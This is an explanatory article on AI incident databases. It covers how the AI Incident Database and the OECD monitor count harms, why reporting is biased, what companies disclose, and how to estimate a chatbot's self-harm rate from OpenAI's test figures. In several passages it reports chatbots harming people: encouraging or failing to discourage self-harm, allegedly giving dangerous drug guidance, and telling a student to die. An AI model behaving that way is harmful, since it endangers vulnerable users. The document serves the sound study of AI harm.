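A parent who gets no answer from a company can tell a journalist what happened, and the published story may then enter a public database of harm from AI. The two best-known are the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which the OECD runs. In spring 2026, the AI Incident Database had 1,460 entries and the OECD monitor had 14,530, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Both rely mostly on news stories, and the tenfold difference comes largely from how each turns stories into entries.

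### How volunteers and editors build the AI Incident Database

Sean McGregor, an engineer, began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), he says he took the idea from aviation, where investigators study past accidents so the whole industry can avoid repeating them. AI companies had no shared record of past failures and kept making the same mistakes.

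Anyone can submit a news story, court filing or social media post. By spring 2026 people had sent in 5,866 items, but 123 named contributors accounted for 4,932 of them. Most contributors submit stories they happen to read. An editor then decides whether each submission describes a new incident.

Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), editors look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or near harm, and at least one source that supports the essential facts. They also ask whether the same harm would probably have happened without the AI. They record allegations without ruling on their truth.

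Under these rules, a pharmacy chatbot's wrong answer about a dose is an incident if a child takes the dose and falls ill, but not if nobody acts on the answer. If a pharmacist notices the error in time, editors can record a near harm, because someone outside the system prevented the injury. They usually record nothing if the chatbot's own safety software blocks the answer, because the safeguard worked.

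Editors add any later article or lawsuit about the same child to the existing entry. If the same chatbot harms a second child in a similar way, they can record a "variant", a separate event with the same system and similar causes and harm. An article reporting that chatbots often get doses wrong, without identifying any cases, counts as an "issue" rather than an incident.

### How software builds the OECD monitor

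The OECD uses software for almost all of this work. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the main steps:

1. Event Registry, a news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD takes the groups that concern AI, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model removes groups that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
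3. The models then classify the individual articles in each group. If they disagree with the group's label, the most common label among the articles wins.
4. Software finds the ten existing entries most similar to the new event, and a language model decides whether it belongs with any of them.

The OECD's definition of an incident covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of legal rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Unlike the AI Incident Database's count of incidents, the OECD monitor's total also includes hazards, which have not yet caused harm.

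The OECD monitor adds articles to an entry for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. If a child falls ill in March, the parents sue in June and a court rules the following year, the AI Incident Database should have one entry for the case, but the OECD monitor could have three.

### Why the larger record is not ten times as complete

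The OECD monitor's 14,530 entries included 5,312 hazards. The other 9,218 were incidents, still more than six times as many as in the AI Incident Database. Software can search far more news than a small group of volunteers can, so some of the extra entries are real additions. Others are duplicates or stories about general trends.

Mengesha and colleagues searched two databases for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm among US users, or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and trend stories. The AI Incident Database had only 12 matching entries, but six concerned individual cases. Raw totals are therefore a poor guide to how many individual cases a database contains. The two searches used somewhat different filters, so the results do not prove that the smaller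 database has better coverage.

Human editors did not remove every trend story either. Of the other six entries in the AI Incident Database, three described safety tests and three combined many cases. One of the combined entries drew on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the 12 entries together covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful events. Two entries accounted for almost all of that estimate, so an entry can represent one person or tens of thousands.

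Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) produced a newer count in *Whose Risks Count?* by combining both databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository, in September 2026. They used AI models to screen the OECD's entries for actual harm and to merge duplicates across the three databases. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, with 6,129 from the OECD monitor and 2,872 from the other two. The OECD figure is a third lower than the monitor's own count of incidents in the spring, even though the monitor adds entries every day.

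### How most harms drop out before anyone counts them

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm must pass before it appears in a database. The percentages below are invented to show how the stages combine. Each is the chance that a harm passes that stage, given that it has passed all the earlier ones.

| Stage | What has to happen | Wrong dose from a chatbot | Robotaxi collision |
|---|---|---:|---:|
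| Detection | Someone notices the harm | 50% | 100% |
| Attribution | Someone connects it with AI | 40% | 95% |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | 50% | 95% |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 5% | 80% |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 50% | 90% |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 90% | 100% |
| **All six** | | **0.2%** | **65%** |

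A parent may think the original illness, rather than the medicine, is making the child sick. A parent who suspects the medicine may blame their own measuring, and one who suspects the chatbot may not have saved the conversation. Few who saved it will contact a journalist, and the journalist may not find the story interesting. A collision, by contrast, happens on a public street, and the car has the company's name on its side.

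The bottom row shows the resulting reporting probability, the chance that a harmful event enters the record. In the pharmacy example, the chatbot made four children ill each month, or 48 a year. At a reporting probability of 0.2%, the database would gain about one entry every nine years. If there were also 48 robotaxi collisions a year, the database would gain about 31 entries a year from them. Someone comparing the entries would conclude that robotaxis were the far bigger problem, although the two harms were equally common.

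Publicity can also change these probabilities. After one widely read story about a wrong dose, more parents would suspect the chatbot and more journalists would look for cases. If attribution rose from 40% to 80% and disclosure from 5% to 20%, the database would gain eight times as many entries even if the number of sick children stayed the same.

A rise in entries is therefore poor evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous. Judging that also requires an estimate of how much people use AI. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and finds that the share of coverage is rising for some, falling for others and intermittent for the rest. These findings describe news coverage, and the harms themselves may have followed a different trend.

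### Which harms the record favours

These databases are most likely to include sudden, dramatic harms that clearly involve AI, especially if the victims speak English and can attract attention, and least likely to include slow or widely spread harms to people with little money or influence. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. Nobody can afford to challenge it, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

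*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how this selection can shape the record of harm to children. The study examined 1,331 reported incidents, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor. Sexualisation (316) and sexual exploitation (131) made up a third of the total, and addiction or compulsive use only 6% (79). The study found no incidents of desensitisation, which was also on its list of possible harms.

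One of the cases shows why sexualised images reach the news. In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates, and the images spread through messaging groups. Journalists had identifiable victims and a clear event to report. By contrast, a child who gradually becomes dependent on a chatbot may suffer serious harm without any single event to report.

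Jiao and colleagues warn that their figures describe public reporting and do not show which harms are most common. They cannot measure the reporting bias because nobody has a full count of harms to children to compare the figures with. Sexualised images might still be the most common serious harm in a complete record.

More direct evidence of bias towards English-language news comes from *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), which describes 109 entries added to the AI Incident Database between February and April 2026. During that period, Atherton was searching news and fact-checking sites in south-eastern Europe for incidents that the database had missed. Of the 22 entries about scams and consumer fraud, nine came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. Most of these scams dated from 2023 or 2024. The additions reflect where Atherton looked, and other neglected regions may have just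 as many missing cases.

Despite these gaps, press records can include people whom companies' feedback channels miss. The girls in Almendralejo had not used the app, so they could not have rated its output or answered a survey of its users.

### How a product team can use the record

A team developing the pharmacy chatbot could start by searching for incidents with similar systems, such as medical software, chatbots and automated customer services. It could then identify what went wrong in each case and write a test for the same failure. The incidents in this table are real, although some of the details are allegations:

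| Reported incident | Type of failure | Test for the pharmacy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A Californian teenager died of an overdose after repeatedly asking ChatGPT about drug use | Dangerous guidance over many conversations | Ask how to exceed a safe dose, rephrasing the question over several days |
| A sepsis alert nearly led staff to give a dialysis patient fluids that may have been unsuitable, but a clinician prevented it | Standard advice that ignores a patient's condition | Ask for a painkiller dose for a child with kidney disease |
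| A helpline chatbot gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders | Ordinary advice that harms a vulnerable group | Mention an eating disorder, then ask about laxatives |
| Washington State's licensing phone system failed to serve callers who asked for Spanish | Poor service in another language | Ask the same dosing questions in Spanish and English, and compare the errors |

The team may not have thought of these failures, and it can test for all of them before it has any customers. NIST intends this use of past incidents in MAP 5.1. However, MAP 5.1 also requires the likelihood, which the database cannot supply. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against using incident counts to compare the safety of systems without knowing how much people use each one.

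The record is also less useful for working out how to fix a fault. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) note in *From Incidents to Insights* that news stories generally lack the technical detail developers need to avoid the same mistake. In one exception they cite, a researcher identified 24 sources of risk from the first pedestrian death involving an autonomous vehicle. He could do so because official investigators had published detailed reports, which do not exist for most incidents.

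Teams can also look up how other organisations responded. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify the responses reported in 6,893 database entries. These responses ranged from restricting a system or paying compensation to denying the problem. The study did not check whether organisations did what they had announced or whether their responses worked, so a team should not copy a remedy just because another company adopted it.

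### Whether developers write about the harms that happen

Model cards, which describe AI models and can include their risks, may show whether developers use these records. Many developers publish model cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. According to *RiskRAG* (2025), about 86% of the site's 450,000 model cards did not mention any risks in July 2024. Of the 64,000 that had a section on risks, only 2,672 had a unique one, so most developers had apparently copied theirs from another card.

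Pooja Rao and colleagues extracted 37,401 mentions of risks from these sections for *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) and reduced them to 2,863 risks tied to specific models. They then compared these with risks identified by researchers and with harms in the AI Incident Database. Allmendinger and colleagues summarise the comparison as showing that developers and researchers pay little attention to fraud and manipulation. Yet scams and consumer fraud were the largest group in Atherton's 109 new entries, though his search in the Balkans partly explains that.

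This is only indirect evidence about learning, because a developer may test for a risk without mentioning it in a model card, and many models on Hugging Face are of little use to a scammer. But a business choosing a model often has only the card to judge it by, so it may never hear about harms that similar models have already caused.

*RiskRAG* also presents a tool that could help by finding relevant past incidents and suggesting risks while a developer writes the card. Developers who helped design the tool said they usually concentrated on technical details and found the suggested risks enlightening. Part of the problem may therefore be that nobody shows developers the record of past incidents while they are writing the card.

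### What companies told their investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they may be liable if they mislead investors. Allmendinger and colleagues used these disclosures to check whether companies had publicly acknowledged the kinds of harm their AI systems were later involved in.

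They used AI models to sort both the incidents and the warnings in companies' filings into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare the company's filings from before and after the event. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Google's owner, Alphabet, had warned investors about. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet did not mention that type of risk before or after the incident.

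| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither before nor after the incident | 950 | 50.0% |
| Both before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |

Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of "social system harms", which damage public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

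The 2% figure depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the risks. When they used seven broad categories instead of 24 types, the share of social system harms that companies never disclosed fell from 98% to 58%, still well above the 33% for system failures. But the broad categories overstate disclosure, because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers then counts as a warning about harm to the news media.

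Disclosure has improved overall. Companies had not disclosed the relevant type of risk for 68% of incidents in 2022, compared with 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies' own incidents do not seem to have been the main reason. The researchers found 972 cases in which a company began to disclose a type of risk, and only 6% came within a year after the company had an incident of that type. Almost all of the 972 came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT had drawn attention to AI in general.

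Companies also rarely acknowledged particular incidents, reporting only 33 of the 1,901 themselves (1.7%). When a company had already disclosed the type of risk involved, it usually left that disclosure unchanged after the incident or revised it without adding anything about that risk.

These findings show that outsiders can learn very little about specific failures from the companies' filings, but they do not show that the companies ignored the incidents. After an accident in October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles, and a company can fix a fault without telling investors. A single incident may also be too small to matter financially to a company as large as Alphabet. The study also leaves out privately owned companies, including OpenAI, which had more recorded incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

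### Whether the fear of lawsuits explains the silence

McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own incident records, but after eight years they largely haven't. He blames liability law. A person who sues for damages must show they were harmed, and a court can order a company to hand over documents. A frank account of what went wrong, who was hurt and why would help the company's engineers, but the injured person's lawyers could also use it against the company.

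He points to a March 2026 trial over social media addiction in which a jury found Meta and Google liable, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. He says companies collect complaints and bug reports but avoid describing them as records of harm.

McGregor's explanation is plausible, but his evidence is mostly his experience of working with companies, researchers and governments. Public data cannot directly test a claim about documents that companies never wrote or never released. Richards and colleagues found an official response, from the developer, the deployer or another party, for only 48 of the 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database in March 2025. Many incidents involving large technology companies had little or no formal response, even when it was clear which company was responsible. That fits McGregor's explanation, but it also fits the simpler explanation that companies had no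 duty to respond and saw no benefit in it.

The securities filings show that liability can also encourage companies to disclose risks. Tesla faces obvious legal risks from crashes, yet it had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents. It told investors that its vehicles had been involved in accidents and that it expected more, including fatal ones. Companies disclosed least about harms to society, for which individuals can seldom sue. If fear of lawsuits were the only reason for silence, companies should have been more open about these harms.

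The threat of a lawsuit can give a company a reason to warn the public in general terms, so that it cannot be accused of hiding a risk, and also a reason not to write down exactly how a particular person was hurt. General warnings are of little use to engineers elsewhere, who need those details.

McGregor proposes that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. At the pharmacy, a lawyer who read about a sick child could tell engineers that the chatbot must ask for a child's weight before suggesting a dose. The engineers could make the change without receiving an account of the injury.

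This could make the pharmacy's chatbot safer, but it would not help other pharmacies, because knowledge of the incident would stay inside the company. Engineers might also fix the wrong thing if they did not know the details. And if the arrangement protected the company as intended, the child's parents could find it harder to prove what had happened. McGregor and the research organisation Arcadia Impact are still working out how such a system might operate, so there are no results yet.

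He recommends that governments start with security incidents, because officials already know how to collect reports of security flaws and companies object less. He sees some promise in H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 that would define the different kinds of AI incident and create a path to federal reporting.

Starting with security would be easier, but it would leave out most of the harms in the public record. Only five of Atherton's 109 entries mainly concerned cybersecurity or similar misuse. Even with the seven about faulty AI agents and other workflow software, the total is 12, or 11%. Security is also where companies are already most willing to accept reports from outside researchers. A parent whose child received a wrong dose would have to wait until the government extended the system to other harms.

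McGregor wants AI companies to eventually adopt aviation's "blameless" approach, in which people report failures because they trust that others will use the information to prevent a repeat. Allmendinger and colleagues favour more pressure and suggest that authorities fine companies for harms that currently cost them nothing. They note that Cruise, Meta and Snap changed their products after pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

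A government could adopt both proposals by promising not to use a company's report against it, while still allowing injured people to sue with other evidence. Companies would then have less reason to avoid writing down what went wrong, and they would still pay for the harm they caused.

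## How to estimate a harm rate when most cases go unreported

The number of entries about a harm in a public database depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability

The harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by exposure, the amount of use in which they could occur. Suppose a health chatbot holds 1 million conversations in a year and one in 1,000 leads to harm. If one in 100 of those harms reaches a database, the database gains 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10 entries. The next year it gains 20. Any of these changes could explain the increase:

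| What changed | Conversations | Harms per 1,000 | Reporting probability | Total harms | Entries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing (first year) | 1 million | 1 | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| More use | 2 million | 1 | 1% | 2,000 | 20 |
| Worse advice | 1 million | 2 | 1% | 2,000 | 20 |
| More press attention | 1 million | 1 | 2% | 1,000 | 20 |
| More use, better advice and more attention | 2 million | 0.5 | 2% | 1,000 | 20 |

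In the last row, the chatbot's rate of harm per conversation has halved, but the number of entries has doubled. Someone who has only the count cannot tell this row from the one in which the advice got worse.

Mengesha and colleagues developed a method for separating these quantities and tried it on chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it. The reporting probability for this harm is very low, because people often hide suicidal thoughts. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided in ChatGPT but not in her therapist, parents or best friend. A death like hers can enter a database only if someone finds the conversation and makes it public.

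### How the method works

An analyst starts with a question in four parts: who or what is at risk, what creates the opportunity for harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. For self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues chose these:

- Subject: conversations between people in the United States and chatbots or similar systems.
- Opportunity: the user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
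- Harmful event: the system encourages the suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them.
- Period: a calendar year, with 2024 compared to 2025.

The wording of the question determines what the answer can mean. An analyst who asked about teenagers who died by suicide would find few exact matches in a database and many near misses, such as adults, or teenagers who survived an attempt. Mengesha and colleagues treat a large number of near misses as a sign that the question is too narrow.

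The analyst then estimates exposure and total harm for both periods, using the best available of four tiers of evidence. The top tier is direct measurement, such as the crash reports that driverless-car companies must file in the United States. If there is no direct measurement, the analyst combines several partial sources. If those are too weak, experts give a plausible range. The last tier is to abstain, which the analyst must do if the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100. The analyst can be only as confident in the result as in the weaker of the two estimates.

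If total harm has grown more slowly than exposure, the harm rate has fallen. The two trends together give one of four categories:

| | Harm rate falling | Harm rate rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating: keep checking that the safeguards work | Escalating: investigate and act urgently |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding: continue the current approach | Concentrating: protect the people still at risk |

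These categories describe whether the rate of a harm is rising or falling, but not how large the harm is. A harm can be "mitigating" and still injure more people every year if use grows faster than the rate falls.

Mengesha and colleagues abstained on several questions. For cyberattacks on large financial firms, one annual survey found that breaches fell from 117 to 50 among firms with at least 1,000 employees, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Nobody had counted failed attacks, so exposure was also unknown. For wrongful arrests after a mistaken facial-recognition match, they found a handful of documented cases a year and no inventory of searches by state and local police.

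They regard "unclassifiable" as a useful finding because it shows governments which data to collect. But a company that publishes nothing about a harm will never receive a bad classification for it.

### The estimate for conversations about self-harm

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* combined this rate with a figure of more than 800 million weekly users, which implies about 1.2 million people a week.

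Such a small percentage is hard to measure. Among 1 million users, 0.15% is 1,500 people, and a detector that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the other users would add about 1,000 more. Software can also underestimate harm. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that the classifier it used to block content sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

Mengesha and colleagues extended OpenAI's figure to all chatbots in the United States in three steps:

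1. They estimated the number of users. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024, and about 18% of its users were American. That makes 25 million Americans. ChatGPT received about 75% of web traffic to the main chatbots, so the total for all chatbots was about 34 million. The same calculation gives 243 million for December 2025.
2. They estimated exposure by applying the 0.15% to each week's users and adding up the results. An average of about 53 million weekly users in 2024 gives 53 million × 0.0015 × 52, or roughly 4 million conversations. An average of about 158 million in 2025 gives roughly 12 million.
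3. They estimated harm by multiplying those conversations by the share of undesired replies from ChatGPT's default model at the time. They put this share at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and 8% from October, when OpenAI updated GPT-5.

Assuming steady growth in users during 2025, the calculation looks like this:

| Period | Relevant conversations | Share that went badly | Conversations that went badly |
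|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2024 | 4.0 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January–July 2025 | 5.4 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August–September 2025 | 2.5 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October–December 2025 | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |
| **All of 2025** | **12.3 million** | **33%** | **4.1 million** |

Mengesha and colleagues classify the harm as mitigating because its rate fell from 60% to 33%, even though the number of bad conversations rose by about two-thirds. They print the change in the rate as 3/1.7, but that fraction is inverted. The number of bad conversations grew by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so the rate changed by a factor of 1.7/3, or about 0.56.

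Total harm was higher in 2025 as a whole, but it had fallen sharply by the end of the year. On the same assumptions, about 650,000 conversations went badly in July and about 130,000 in December. The December figure is close to the one for January 2024, when chatbots had a seventh as many American users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a reversal within a period, but comparing quarters instead of years would have shown this one.

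OpenAI counted the users who had at least one conversation about suicide in a week, rather than the number of conversations. Someone who discussed suicide five times in one week was therefore counted once, and was counted again in every other week they discussed it.

### What the databases showed for the same years

Anyone relying on the AI Incident Database would have reached a very different conclusion, because its matching entries covered two harmful events in 2024 and at least 10,014 in 2025, a 5,000-fold increase. Almost all of the increase came from two trend stories, one about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms, and the other about OpenAI's statement on suicidal users.

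OpenAI's statement describes people in distress who talked to ChatGPT. That is a measure of exposure, and some of those people received good replies, so the statement does not belong in a count of harm. An entry that repeats OpenAI's figures also cannot confirm an estimate that uses them.

Individual cases rose only from two in 2024 to six in 2025 in the AI Incident Database, and from one to three in the OECD monitor.

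If exposure tripled and the harm rate fell to 0.56 of its earlier level, recorded cases should have risen by a factor of about 1.7. They tripled in the AI Incident Database, which would mean that the reporting probability rose by a factor of about 1.8. More press coverage of chatbots and suicide could explain the difference, but so could chance, because there were only eight recorded cases in two years. The estimate also implies that about one bad conversation in 700,000 led to an individual entry in 2025.

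### How certain the classification is

The analyst chooses an uncertainty factor for each of the four estimates. A factor of 2 means a 95% chance that the true value lies between half and double the estimate. Mengesha and colleagues chose 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, and describe both as rough. A computer then drew many sets of four values from these ranges and classified each set, treating changes of less than about 5% as flat. Of these sets, 58.6% were mitigating, 31.6% were unclassifiable and 9.8% were escalating.

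The 58.6% figure is lower than the share of simulation draws in which the harm rate fell. Under the published formulas, the rate fell in about 82% of the draws, rose in about 14% and barely changed in the rest. To penalise disagreement between the draws, the method subtracts the 14% from the 82%, divides the remaining 68% between the categories and labels everything else unclassifiable. If the inputs are right, the probability that the rate fell is therefore more than 80%.

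But the result depends heavily on the chosen factors. If the factor for harm were 3 instead of 2, the weight on "mitigating" would drop to about 39% and the weight on "unclassifiable" would rise to about 49%. The method has no formula for choosing the factors.

A factor of 2 is also far too narrow a range for the total number of bad conversations, because the estimate of that total uses failure rates from deliberately difficult tests. The factor of 2 is defensible only as a guess about errors that differ between 2024 and 2025.

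### Why the falling rate depends on OpenAI's tests

Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's share of undesired replies, so dividing harm by exposure gives back that share. If the true share of users discussing suicide were 0.3% instead of 0.15%, exposure and harm would both double and the rate for 2025 would still be 33%. User numbers affect the rate only by giving busier months more weight. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore comes from averaging OpenAI's own results, and the rest of the calculation does not test it.

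OpenAI selected its test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and warned that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic", so the true number of bad conversations in 2025 was probably well below 4 million. OpenAI published some results only as charts or relative changes. It published none for models before GPT-4o, so the 60% for early 2024 is an assumption.

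OpenAI estimated that undesired replies about suicide and self-harm in real conversations had fallen by 65% since the August version of GPT-5. This is close to the 60% reduction, from 20% to 8%, that Mengesha and colleagues assumed for October. The estimate gives some support for the direction of the trend, although it comes from the same company.

The test results themselves proved unstable. In October 2025 OpenAI published scores for the August and October versions of GPT-5. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave new scores for the same two versions. These are the shares of replies that broke OpenAI's rules:

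| Test | Version of GPT-5 | Published in October | Published in November |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Intent to self-harm | August | 12.6% | 10.7% |
| Intent to self-harm | October | 6.7% | 10.7% |
| Instructions for self-harm | August | 19.5% | 14.2% |
| Instructions for self-harm | October | 11.0% | 5.7% |

The October version's advantage disappeared on the first test and grew on the second. The two models had not changed, so the differences must have come from how OpenAI tested them. OpenAI had warned in October that later measurements might not be comparable, and an analyst who took one version's score from each document could find a trend that did not exist.

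Outside tests can catch failures that a company overlooks. In October 2026, Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), published the same month, covered a report of failures in the system that should warn parents. Such tests show serious faults remained, but they do not measure how often those faults occur in ordinary use, so they cannot confirm or refute the trend.

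### When biases cancel and when they do not

Mengesha and colleagues argue that unreliable figures can still show a reliable trend, because a constant bias cancels out. If OpenAI's tests made failures look ten times as common as they really were, the true rates would be 6% in 2024 and 3.3% in 2025, but the rate would still have fallen to 0.56 of its earlier level. This is a good answer to the complaint that the tests were too hard.

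Comparing 2024 with 2025 works only if the bias is the same in both years. The fall would disappear if the 2025 figures understated failures by a factor 1.8 times as large as the 2024 figures did. There are specific reasons to suspect that the bias changed in this direction, though perhaps by less.

OpenAI built its tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which favours newer models. If two models each fail in 5% of conversations, and their failures are unrelated, the older model would score zero on a test made up of its own failures and the newer one would score 95%, although they are equally safe.

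Clinicians' ratings suggest that the improvement was smaller than the estimate assumes. OpenAI asked mental health clinicians to judge replies to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and they found 52% fewer undesired replies from the October version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The estimate's figures of 60% and 8% imply an 87% reduction.

Other companies' chatbots are a further problem, because Mengesha and colleagues assumed that they improved at the same time and by the same amount as ChatGPT. Competitors were growing, and by the end of 2025 they had more than a third of the traffic. Changing these assumptions gives a range of results:

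| Assumption | Harm rate in 2025 (60% in 2024) |
|---|---:|
| The original estimate | 33% |
| Other companies' chatbots, with 37% of conversations from August, did not improve | 43% |
| ChatGPT improved only from October, and only by the clinicians' 52% | 49% |
| Both of these | 53% |

The rate falls in every row, so the direction of the trend is fairly robust unless other chatbots got worse, but the size of the fall is not robust. In the last row, the number of bad conversations rises from 2.4 million to 6.5 million, which is much less reassuring than the original estimate.

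OpenAI's newer results do not directly extend the series into 2026. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe replies about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in long conversations and by 39% in a test across several conversations, but it does not give the underlying rates. A 50% improvement could mean that safe replies rose from 40% to 60%, removing a third of the failures, or from 60% to 90%, removing three-quarters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with its own.

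An outside evaluator with access to real conversations could measure the rate directly. Clinicians would read a random sample of conversations about suicide from each year and judge them all by the same rules. With 1,000 conversations a year and rates of about 60% and 33%, each rate would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

### How to put bounds on unreported cases

Clinicians might need users' consent to read such private conversations, and the users who refused might have had worse experiences. Statisticians deal with these missing cases by calculating bounds, the lowest and highest values that the evidence allows. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, recommend the economist Charles Manski's version of this method for studying AI incidents.

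Suppose 1,000 people discuss suicide with a chatbot and 400 let clinicians read what it said. The clinicians find that 40 of those 400 conversations went badly, or 10%. The other 600 might all have gone well or all have gone badly, so the true rate for the 1,000 is between 40/1,000 and 640/1,000, or 4% to 64%. The width of this range, 60 percentage points, equals the share of people who refused. Inviting ten times as many people would not narrow it if the same share refused.

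Narrower bounds require an assumption about the people who refused. If their conversations went badly at least as often as those of the people who agreed, but at most three times as often, the rate is between 10% and 22%. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people agree again the following year, and only 16 of their conversations went badly. Without an assumption, the bounds are about 2% to 62%, which overlap almost completely with the first year's. With the same assumption, they are 4% to 9%, and the analyst can conclude that the rate fell. Readers can then decide whether they believe the assumption.

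Public reports are harder to work with because nobody knows how many cases are missing, so the analyst has to set bounds on the probability that a case is reported. Mengesha and colleagues do a version of this for a type of cryptocurrency investment fraud in which criminals often use AI-generated images or video. Victims made about 42,000 complaints to the FBI in 2024. Surveys suggest that only 4.8% of consumer fraud victims complain to an official body or a Better Business Bureau, which would imply around 850,000 victims.

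Those surveys date from 2005 to 2017 and cover fraud in general. If the true share of victims who complain were between 2% and 10%, the number of victims would be between 420,000 and 2.1 million. Complaints rose to about 62,000 in 2025, but an increase in that share from 4% to 6% would explain the whole rise.

Dividing recorded incidents by use gives the harm rate multiplied by the reporting probability, so it does not correct for unreported cases. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) made this calculation for the most advanced AI systems in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI. They combined press incidents, lawsuits and companies' moderation figures into one index, and user numbers, computing and business spending into another. Between 2023 and 2025, recorded incidents grew about 3.8-fold and use about 19-fold, so recorded incidents per unit of use fell by 80%.

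Trout and colleagues infer that the systems are becoming more reliable. The fall in the ratio was large and persisted when they left out any one data source. However, they suspect that the press reports a shrinking share of failures as AI becomes routine, which would lower the ratio even if the systems were no safer. In the one comparison that used a single company's data, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew almost as fast as ChatGPT messages from 2024 to 2025, and the ratio fell by only 12.5%. Better detection may have kept that ratio from falling further, and the figures include harms that OpenAI prevented.

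### Why a bad reply is not an injury

The estimate of 4 million bad conversations for 2025 does not measure injuries. OpenAI counted a reply as undesired if it did not fully comply with the company's guidelines, so a kind reply that failed to suggest professional help could be counted along with one that encouraged suicide. The clinicians who judged such replies agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

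Srivastava and Sah separate the steps between a system's failure and its consequences:

expected loss = chance of failure × chance that a failure causes harm × average severity of the harm

OpenAI's tests concern only the first of these. Four million bad conversations would cause 400 injuries if one in 10,000 led to an injury, and four if one in a million did. Both figures are hypothetical, because no one has measured how often bad conversations lead to injury. To measure this, researchers would have to follow users after their conversations and work out what would have happened without the chatbot.

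Srivastava and Sah wrote their formula for automated systems, such as trading software, whose errors cause harm unless someone stops them. It fits chatbots less well, because a person can ignore a bad reply, and a long series of acceptable replies might still draw someone away from friends who would have helped. The formula also leaves out benefits. The estimate implies that about 8 million conversations went well in 2025, and some may have prevented an injury. Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis should subtract the harm that AI prevents.

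Severity needs its own scale. MIT's incident tracker uses a language model to read reports from the AI Incident Database and score each incident's severity in ten categories of harm, so one incident can score high for one kind of harm and low for another. According to MIT, the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as closely as two experts agree with each other. MIT still advises users to treat patterns in the scores as indicative, because the model makes mistakes and people choose which incidents to submit.

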